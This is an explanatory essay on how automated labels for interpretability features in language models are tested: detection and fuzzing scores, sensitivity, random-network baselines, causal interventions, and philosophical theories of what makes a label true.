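Both tests are good at exposing labels that are too narrow, if the passages include weak activations. For one feature, a label written from the top examples described buffers that separate or protect things, and scored 0.74 on detection. A label written from the whole range of activations added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and scored 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the label written from the whole range was a vague one about prepositions and possession and scored 0.54, while the label from the top examples scored 0.89. Neither way of choosing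 examples is always better, so it makes sense to write labels both ways and test them on the whole range.

### Rare features and balanced tests

Half of the passages in these tests activate the feature. In ordinary text, fewer than 0.01% of passages activate any given feature, according to Paulo and colleagues. This difference can make a label look far better than it is.

Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and a judge using its label is right about 95% of active tokens and 95% of inactive ones. A balanced test would report a score of 95%. But a million tokens of ordinary text contain 100 active tokens and 999,900 inactive ones. The judge correctly picks 95 of the active tokens and wrongly picks 5% of the others, which is 49,995. The share of picked tokens that are active is

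95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.0019

or about 0.2%. For half of the picks to be right, the judge could wrongly accept only about one inactive token in 10,500. A test with 100 inactive examples can't measure such a low error rate. A judge who wrongly accepts one inactive token in 1,000 would usually make no mistakes on 100 of them, yet only about 9% of that judge's picks in ordinary text would be active.

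Only some of the wrong picks count against the label. Some are the judge's mistakes, and others are tokens that fit the label even though the feature is inactive on them. The problem also affects only inferences from the text to the feature. If we conclude that the feature is active because the text fits the label, we will nearly always be wrong. When the feature is active, though, the label is still right about the text 95% of the time, however rare the feature is. Anyone who wants to use a feature to detect harmful requests, for example, needs to know how often it is active on them, and a detection score doesn't measure that.

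### Testing the feature on new text

A more direct approach is to collect text that fits the label and see whether it activates the feature. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels that OpenAI had published for GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. The team also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label.

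Only 64% of the words that fit a label activated its neuron (the label's precision), and only 50% of the words that activated a neuron fit its label (the label's recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Another, labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Huang and colleagues explain how such labels could have scored so well. The simulation score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. But if one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is only about 0.5%, so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

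The study makes the labels look somewhat worse than they were, for two reasons. It counted any activation above zero, and later work suggests that weak activations contribute little to a model's output. Many labels were also too vague to have a definite precision. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't make clear whether "mozzarella" should activate the neuron. These problems probably explain some of the errors, but they don't explain why a weekday neuron fails to activate on "Thursday".

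When text fits a feature's label but doesn't activate the feature, either the label is badly worded or the feature is unreliable. To separate these possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu tested features without their labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it for ten similar texts. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it. When they added an automatically generated label to the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

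The team applied the test to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, checked whether these failures were due to poorly written texts. They judged that 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, as one would expect from feature absorption.

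About 6% of well-scored features therefore have a serious problem that their scores don't reveal. The true share could be higher, because the team tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They dropped features that were too rare to supply 15 examples and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their examples. The test can also miss a gap in a feature's activity if the examples have the same gap. If a feature for words beginning with S is never active on "short", none of its examples will show "short" as an activating word, and a model that imitates those examples may not use the word.

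### Tests that need no written label

Paulo and Belrose had people pick out the one passage in five that doesn't activate a feature, a test that also works with a model as the judge. That passage, called the intruder, always activates some other feature, so it doesn't stand out merely because it activates no features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with people's at 0.84, although people usually did somewhat better.

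The intruder test measures whether a feature has a recognisable pattern, and comparing its result with the detection score helps show whether the label or the feature is at fault. If a judge finds the intruder easily but the label has a low detection score, the label probably needs rewriting. If the judge can't find the intruder, rewriting the label won't help much. As with detection, a judge can succeed with only a rough idea of the pattern, because the intruder is seldom about a similar subject.

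Paulo and Belrose also took all five passages from the same feature, four from one level of activation and the fifth from another. When the four were the feature's strongest examples and the fifth was among its weakest, a Llama model identified the fifth 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Strong and weak activations of a feature therefore often differ in content, which is a reason to report the range of activations over which a label was tested.

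A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with a small embedding model and measures whether activating passages are more similar to each other than to other passages. Its scores correlated with human accuracy at only 0.48. The embedding model compares whole passages and is not very sensitive to which token activates the feature.

### Dead salmon and random networks

A label can pass all these tests and still describe something the network didn't learn. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem to a famous case in neuroscience.

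When researchers search a dictionary of features for one that matches a concept, some features will match by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 50,000 out of a million features would match this way. A 2009 study demonstrated the same problem in brain scanning by showing a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain separately and found some that appeared to respond. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for a million features gives 5 in 100 million.

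That correction removes only coincidences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it is harder to catch effects that are well above chance but just as large in a network with random weights. To find these, researchers have to run the whole analysis on such a network and compare the results.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for labelled dictionaries. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained dictionaries on five versions of each model:

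- the normal trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which a token received a new random embedding every time it appeared

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 features from each dictionary and judged the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest, the randomised versions did noticeably worse than the trained one.

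A feature from one of the random, untrained networks shows why this can happen. It was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. Even a random network gives each token the same embedding every time, so a dictionary can find a direction for that token. The label "papers" is true of this feature, and a good test should accept it, but the high score is not evidence that the network had learned a concept.

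Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in the randomised ones, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. They say that dictionaries may capture much more from trained networks than from random ones, and that their result concerns average scores. They tested one family of models and used one model to write the labels.

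In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and instead made part of the dictionary random. In two versions, they froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones, on a test of causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak.

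These close matches depend heavily on the third version, which is less random than it sounds. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6u satisfies the rule, so training can still turn every item a long way towards a useful direction. The stricter versions did worse. With fixed directions, the causal editing score was 0.57–0.62, and with a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on detection. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, an untrained dictionary scored just 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Training therefore does affect the scores, but they can't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

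Their experiment on artificial data supports the same point without that complication, because the true features were known. The data came from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth, Top-k, recovered 43%.

Random comparisons can take little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can often randomise a single block or rotate the activations without retraining, and that 20 random versions are enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses. That exemption seems right for a first label, but not for a published claim that the network has learned the concept.

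### One label for many features

Detection tests one feature at a time, so it can't show that the same label would fit a hundred others. McCann, who counted the 101 features labelled "plural nouns", calls this descriptive collision. In that collection of 722 features, 82% share a label with at least one other. Identifying a single feature takes 9.5 bits of information, where each bit answers one yes-or-no question. The label supplies 6.65 bits on average, so a reader must still choose among about seven features.

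These figures probably overstate how common the problem is. Many of the labelled features came from research on grammatical number, so plural nouns were bound to appear often. The model may also represent plural nouns separately in several layers, which would explain some of the repetition. But the collection has only 722 features, and a dictionary with millions has far more opportunities for features to share a label.

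McCann proposes a discrimination score as a remedy. For each feature, a program finds its neighbours, the other features most often active on the same texts. The judge then receives the label and two texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the text that fits the label better. A label that is equally true of both features scores about 0.5, however well it does on detection. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as detection. McCann has not yet run it.

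One proposal that takes less computation is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to 0.009. This seems a poor measure, because it gives a true label almost no credit, and an annotator could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural". The discrimination score is better because rewording a label raises the score only if it gives the judge new information.

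### Testing what a feature causes

All the tests so far concern when a feature is active. Intervention scoring, the third test from Paulo and colleagues, concerns its effect. The model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A judge model then calculates how probable the label is, given each continuation. The score is the average of

log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text)

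and it is high when the altered text makes the label much easier to guess. The comparison has to use interventions of equal strength, because any feature will seem to have a clear meaning if it is turned up until the model repeats one word.

One feature of Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the text that activated it, and its label had a detection score of only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look meaningless from their inputs have a clear effect. A good intervention score doesn't show whether the model normally uses the feature to produce that effect.

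Huang and colleagues used a stricter intervention. If a neuron represents years, then copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ranked neurons by the scores of their labels and swapped the activations of the top ones. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better. The layers therefore contained neurons with the right effects, but the labels were little help in finding them. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron was enough.

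Activations alone can't establish a feature's effect on the output. Suppose two quantities in a network, a and b, are always equal on natural text. A network whose output depends on a and one whose output depends on b would then produce the same activations and outputs on that text, but setting a to zero would change the output of only the first. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves more generally that no statistic based only on activations and outputs can determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activations in a direction in which they don't vary on natural text.

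They also measured how much this matters in practice, using four combinations of model and dictionary. When they removed single features, predictions based on how activations varied with the output had the right sign in only 17–35% of the cases where there was any effect. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the method used only the activations at the last token of each prompt, and so predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases. Computing a gradient takes one extra pass through the network per prompt, so there is little reason to predict a feature's effect from its activations instead.

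Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In their example, the lowest-level claim is that some activations predict whether a model will refuse to answer. The next is that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. The highest is that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it answered. Evidence for a claim at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. They place scores for automated labels at the lowest level. Even a claim about which inputs a feature responds to can need an experiment, as with the supposed "video" feature that turned out to respond to recorded evidence.

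Interventions can mislead as well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The edited direction had two parts. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit used the signal from the first part to activate the second, which changed the model's answer by a route the model didn't otherwise use. The opposite error is also possible, since removing a feature the model does use may not change the answer if another pathway takes over.

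Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers add the dictionary's reconstruction error back unchanged, compare the edit with others of the same size, use feature values that occur in real text, and check for changes in unrelated behaviour. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, Templeton and colleagues added the error back unchanged, but they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, well above what occurs in real text. The experiment therefore showed what the feature can do to the model's output, but was weaker evidence of what it does in normal use.

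### Matching claims to tests

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" can express any of the claims below, so researchers who publish a label should state which claims their tests support.

| Claim | Test it needs | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| "Responds to X" | Sensitivity: collect or write new text containing X and count how often the feature is active | The new text leaves out a kind of X that the feature misses |
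| "Responds only to X" | Detection and fuzzing on the whole range of activations, with sentence pairs that differ only in X | The feature responds to something that nobody thought to separate from X |
| "Responds to X but not to similar things" | Detection with near misses as the inactive passages | The judge never sees the near miss that matters |
| "Is the feature for X" | Discrimination scoring against the most similar features | A feature outside the comparison fits the label equally well |
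| "Shows that the network learned X" | The same analysis on a network with random weights | The random network differs from the trained one in some irrelevant way |
| "Causes Y" | An intervention, compared with equally large changes to other features | The effect appears only at unnatural strengths |
| "Is what the model uses to produce Y" | Interventions at natural values, with tests of later steps and alternative pathways | Another pathway hides the feature's role |

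## What makes a label true

Several labels for one feature can pass the same tests, so we need some view of what makes a label true to choose between them. We can't ask a designer what a feature means, because nobody designed the features of a neural network. Even when a system's parts have names, those names help less than one would expect in deciding which labels are true.

### Names in a causal diagram

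A causal diagram shows which things affect which. In a standard example, the season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks far easier to understand than a neural network. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that it looks easier mostly because of the names of its variables.

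The argument's first premise is that the mathematics doesn't depend on the names. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler independently runs on 20%, and either one wets the pavement. The pavement is then wet on 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of days, and it rained on 0.3 / 0.44 = 68% of those. A program that used random strings in place of "rain" and "sprinkler" would still give 68%. Wentworth notes that the same diagram could describe sleep, where the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect sleep quality, and sleep quality affects the next day's productivity.

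The second premise is that interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal symbols to things in the world. Wentworth's example of success is a neuron that reliably activates in response to trees. To interpret a node in a diagram the same way, a researcher would have to ignore its name and work out what it corresponds to. According to Wentworth, we are no better at doing this for nodes than for neurons. A node named "tree" is therefore no better understood than an unnamed neuron, and the neuron's lack of a name at least makes it obvious that we don't know what it represents.

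The worry is much older than deep learning. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", names that credit a piece of a program with an ability its author hopes it has. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his argument that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it implements part of understanding.

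Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that stored the statement that happiness is a state of mind. Replacing "state of mind" with "G1073" makes the statement look much less impressive. Yudkowsky goes further and replaces all the names, so that nobody could tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

The "Golden Gate Bridge" label does better on this test. Templeton and colleagues named the feature after looking at what activated it, so if the label were lost, another team could probably arrive at a similar one, though perhaps in other words. A label based on evidence can still mislead once people start using it, because they bring in the word's other associations. Mitchell describes this happening with tests named after skills. When machines outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", headlines said that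 computers were becoming better than humans at reading.

### What designers can supply

In a comment on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the point about names but considers the title too strong. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the network less interpretable. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't understand either. Byrnes expects probabilistic models to reach billions of unlabelled nodes if researchers scale them up to human-level AI. His reply is correct about the amount of work, but it doesn't address Wentworth's claim about a single node and a single neuron.

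Another reply is that engineers fix what the symbols mean. The value of "season" may come from a calendar, and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Such a name records how the node gets its value, which is evidence about what the node tracks. But this evidence is reliable only while the connection holds. If the pipe bursts, the "sprinkler" node still tracks the valve but no longer tracks the water. Variables in ordinary software also stop matching their names, and many bugs are of this kind. The reply also covers only nodes whose values engineers supply, not those that a model learns for itself.

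A system can be large and still readable. The Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz are too complex for any one person to understand completely, yet people can find the part that handles light or infection and change it. They can do this because people divided these systems into parts with separate jobs and corrected the parts that didn't work. That work also made the parts' names useful. Giving something a name doesn't guarantee that the name is accurate, even in Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense facts.

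The simulators also show that Wentworth's second premise is too strong. Someone could recognise that part of a network computes a Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies, without knowing what the signal represents. That would be progress in interpretability, even though it wouldn't link the signal to anything in the world. The rest of Wentworth's argument is still important. A name reflects what somebody intended or believed about a symbol, and we need separate evidence that they were right.

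### One unit and three labels

When training produces a feature, nobody has intended it to mean anything. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who is refused a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, asks what its output of 13,483 means, and is told that it means nothing by itself. The bank can explain why the final score is about credit, because the programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have ended up estimating people's political affiliation. Nobody set a similar target for the neuron's output.

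Philosophers divide Lucie's question into two parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends separating the vehicle, the thing inside the system that carries a meaning, from the content, the meaning it carries. The vehicle of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is a direction in Sonnet's residual stream, and its content, if the label is right, is the bridge. A theory of content explains why a vehicle has one content rather than another.

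A simple case makes the theories easier to compare. Suppose a unit in an image network is active on every picture of a tree in a dataset and on nothing else. All the trees have green leaves above a brown trunk, nothing else in the dataset is green above brown, and there is no broccoli. The labels "tree", "green above brown" and "tree or broccoli" then fit the data equally well. They differ only on other pictures:

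| New picture | "Tree" | "Green above brown" | "Tree or broccoli" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare tree in winter | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Broccoli, green all over | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Green lampshade on a brown stand | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Researchers should use such pictures when they can get them, but the pictures can't always settle what the unit stands for. Suppose the unit is active on both bare trees and broccoli. "Tree or broccoli" then describes its activity best, but the unit could still stand for trees and respond to broccoli by mistake, just as a smoke alarm set off by steam is still a smoke alarm. More pictures of broccoli won't tell us whether the response is a mistake.

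### What makes the unit active

The simplest theory is that a unit stands for whatever activates it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected this theory for minds. When someone sees a dog, the causes of the resulting brain state include the dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and the theory doesn't determine which of them the state is about. Similarly, a tree and a patch of green pixels above brown ones both activate our unit.

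The theory has a deeper problem with mistakes. If a horse in bad light causes the same brain state as a dog, the theory implies that the state means "dog or horse in bad light", so the state is correct in both cases. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Likewise, broccoli can't activate our unit by mistake, because anything that activates the unit becomes part of what it means. One fix is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, but then somebody has to decide whether winter and supermarkets are normal conditions for an image network.

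Statistical versions of the theory have the same weakness. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, defines a set of neurons as denoting a property if a second model can detect the property from their activations alone, with a score above some threshold. Allen notes that one set can denote several properties at once. Our unit would denote all three properties, with identical scores on the original data.

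Allen's experiment also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The network chose which chess piece to move, and a linear model reading its neurons predicted which side had more valuable pieces with 77% accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would have been 76% accurate, though Allen calls the linear model's accuracy high. A more complex model reached 81%, which is better evidence that the neurons contained the information, but not that the network used it.

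Cappelen and Dever describe a case like "green above brown", but with a property that may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. A network trained to detect stop signs responds to some structural property of photographs, which they call S. Training shows only that most of the positive examples had S and most of the negative ones lacked it, which gives little reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in new pictures. Often they don't, since a few pieces of coloured tape on a sign can stop a network from recognising it. Cappelen and Dever add that calling this a misclassification begs the question, because the network made no mistake if it was detecting S all along.

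### What training selected it for

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports that most philosophers of cognitive science consider causal relations insufficient for content and think it also depends on a system's history. According to the best-known theories of this kind, called teleosemantic, a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to, and its function is what evolution selected it for. Toads, for example, evolved a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models, with training in place of evolution, so that a configuration of weights gets its function from the part it played in lowering the loss.

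Under this theory, a unit can respond to something by mistake. If the training pictures contained no broccoli, responding to broccoli never lowered the loss, so training can't have selected the unit for that. The label "tree or broccoli" is then wrong, even if broccoli reliably activates the unit. If the training pictures did include broccoli and the network had to put it in the same class as trees, the same label could be right.

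The theory gives no basis for choosing between "tree" and "green above brown", though. If every tree in the training pictures was green above brown and nothing else was, responding to trees and responding to green above brown lowered the loss by the same amount on every picture.

The theory also has a strange consequence. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a human being, Swampman, who has no evolutionary history. Suppose a random number generator similarly produced the exact weights of a trained network. The copy would give the same outputs and the same result on every test of every label, but the theory implies that all the labels would be false because nothing had selected the copy's features. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman's states have no settled content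 at first but acquire it as he learns from feedback and develops stable habits. That reply is less helpful for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, because such a network doesn't learn from its successes and failures in use.

Still, the theory explains why the label "papers" seemed unimpressive even though it was accurate. The feature belonged to an untrained network, so training had not selected it for anything.

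Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, and *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses the objection that this task concerns relations between words and not the world. If so, training might have selected the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature only because it helps predict certain words, and the bridge itself might have played no part. One answer is that indirect connections to the world can be enough, since people today can think about Aristotle even though they can only know about him through texts and testimony.

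### What later layers do with it

A unit's content may also depend on what the rest of the system does with it. Landau and Keren emphasise this and see mechanistic interpretability as the way to investigate it in large models. Williams and colleagues give an example from research on whether language models have beliefs. Early studies found that a classifier could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, objected that an internal state counts as a belief only if the model uses it, and later researchers added interventions to check that the state affected the output.

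This theory separates the three labels better than the others do. Suppose the network writes captions, and our unit is active on a picture of broccoli on a plate. If the later layers combine the unit with one for plates to produce the word "vegetables", they are using its response to broccoli, and "tree or broccoli" is a fair label. If they ignore the unit whenever there is a plate, "tree" is better, because the network treats the response as an error. If they use the unit only to estimate the colours of a scene, "green above brown" is best.

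Different later units might use the same unit in different ways, so that unit could need a separate label for each use. The later units have no labels either, and we have to work out what they stand for from whatever uses them. This continues until the network's output, which is a caption in words that people already understand. If the network learned the word "tree" only from pictures in which all trees were green above brown, its own use of the word is as ambiguous as the unit, and the caption is about trees only because people use "tree" more widely.

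The usual tools can fail for the same reason. In one method, researchers repeatedly remove from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a property, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding argues that this method can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. In our example, removing everything that predicts "tree" would also remove everything that predicts "green above brown". Setting the unit to a chosen value is more informative, but researchers still have to interpret the effects.

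### What an interpreter finds useful

Perhaps we should ask which label is most useful instead of looking for one correct content. Someone who sorts summer photographs of parks can use any of the three labels, and "tree" is the shortest. Someone who wants to run the network in winter needs to know whether it depends on green leaves, and someone who wants to use it in a supermarket needs to know how it responds to broccoli.

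The usefulness theory can reject a label like "bicycle", which would predict the unit's activity badly for all three users, but it has trouble explaining why a useful label works. "Tree" and "green above brown" are equally useful in the park, yet at most one of them correctly predicts the unit's activity in winter, and that was already the case before anyone took the network outside the park. Usefulness can justify choosing one accurate label over another, or a short label over a precise one, but it doesn't determine whether a label's predictions are accurate.

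### When two triggers are one concept

Even after a researcher has found everything that activates a unit, the truth of its label depends on whether those things belong together. In 1985, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity can't decide this, because any two things are alike in countless ways. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than ten tonnes. In their view, people's theories about how the world works hold a concept together by determining which similarities matter.

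Someone thinking about forests and vegetables would see two unrelated things in a unit labeled "tree or broccoli". Someone who studies how plants branch could see a single pattern in both and label the same unit "branching plant". The two people would agree about every activation but disagree about whether the unit is polysemantic. Similarly, the cat and car neuron in Inception v1 went from two meanings to one once Cammarata thought of V shapes.

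The kind of tracing that Tigges and colleagues used to sort a neuron's activations into modes can provide some evidence here. If trees and broccoli activate our unit by the same route and have the same effects afterwards, the network treats them as one thing. This test relies on the network's computation rather than the labeller's ideas about plants, although researchers still have to decide how similar two routes must be to count as the same.

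A network may also draw distinctions that people have no word for. The property S could be one, and so could some features of scientific models that match no established category. An annotator who has to label such a feature will choose the nearest familiar phrase, which makes the feature seem closer to a human concept than it is.

### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for such cases, on the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Its main evidence comes from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised experts. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of the concepts that are new to them.

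The proposal is partly a defence against wishful mnemonics. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in unknown ways. This label resembles McDermott's "G0034", except that people are supposed to learn its meaning by using it.

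They also built a simple version of the idea. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary, put it in prompts, and train only its embedding to make the model more likely to give the preferred answers in a set of examples. All other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In two of their three experiments, they use a new word to communicate a human concept to a model. In one, replacing "ensure" with a new word made Google's Gemma follow requests for long answers much more often. In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten guesses 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance. A new word for "diverse" raised that chance considerably.

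The third experiment goes from the machine to people, which is the direction that matters for labels. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for what it scored highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely not "good". The difference is small. It shows that the model can use the word, but not that people learned anything from it.

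The most obvious objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express any concept people can understand. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Having the word "house", for example, lets English speakers form "houseboat". Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen, because machines that surpass people will use concepts that people don't have yet.

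A more serious problem for labelling is that the new word is an additional input, not a label for something already in the network. The researchers choose the examples that give it meaning. To label a unit this way, they would have to build the examples from the unit's activity, and people would still have to work out what the examples have in common.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small Gemma model, then asked the model for synonyms and descriptions of them, although its training had included neither. To test each synonym or description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how far each version of the prompt moved the model's answers from its normal ones toward the training examples, as a fraction of the full difference.

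| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions look accurate on average, but a high score doesn't show that a description means the same thing as the word. The description for "wrong answers" was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, leave sentences unfinished and make spelling mistakes. It scored higher than the word itself because following it produces wrong answers, but that isn't what "wrong" means. Gemini, a stronger Google model, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. For the "like" word, the researchers suspect that Gemini based its description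 partly on how often Gemma used "like", not just on what Gemma wrote about the word.

One of the synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models similarly but seems unrelated to human readers. The researchers relied on their own reaction to judge that it seems unrelated, so how foreign it is to other people is less clear. Someone who heard "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing.

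The best evidence for the proposal comes from a concept that has no ordinary name. The researchers trained a new word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% when given five examples instead. So people can use a word to control a property of a model's answers even when they can't describe what those answers have in common.

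### Whether there is one right answer

Realists about features believe that a network has its own concepts, which labels describe correctly or incorrectly. Williams and colleagues find this assumption in talk of "ground truth" features and in the habit of treating feature splitting as a failure. They see no reason to expect a single correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating only one level as real, and the best level depends on the question. On this view, a broad feature and the narrower ones it splits into could both be legitimate.

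Realists can point out that different networks often arrive at similar internal structures. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, this happens because the networks are all approximating the same reality. If so, the world might determine which features are right. For evidence, researchers give two models the same inputs, measure how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, and check whether the two sets of similarities match. The match improves as models get larger and more capable.

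Landau and Keren object that a match doesn't show what either model represents. In the tree unit example, a model that detects trees and a model that detects green above brown would have identical activations on the original pictures, so they would match perfectly. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental matches. Correcting for this removed many of the reported similarities, though more local ones remained.

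The realist and the pluralist can both be partly right, because they mostly address different choices. People choose which units to examine, how finely to divide them and which words to use, and the network doesn't force any of these choices. Once they have chosen a unit and a claim about it, such as "this unit is active on bare trees" or "later layers use it to write 'tree'", the network determines whether the claim is true. Neither side can justify calling the unit's response to broccoli a mistake without also specifying what the unit is for.

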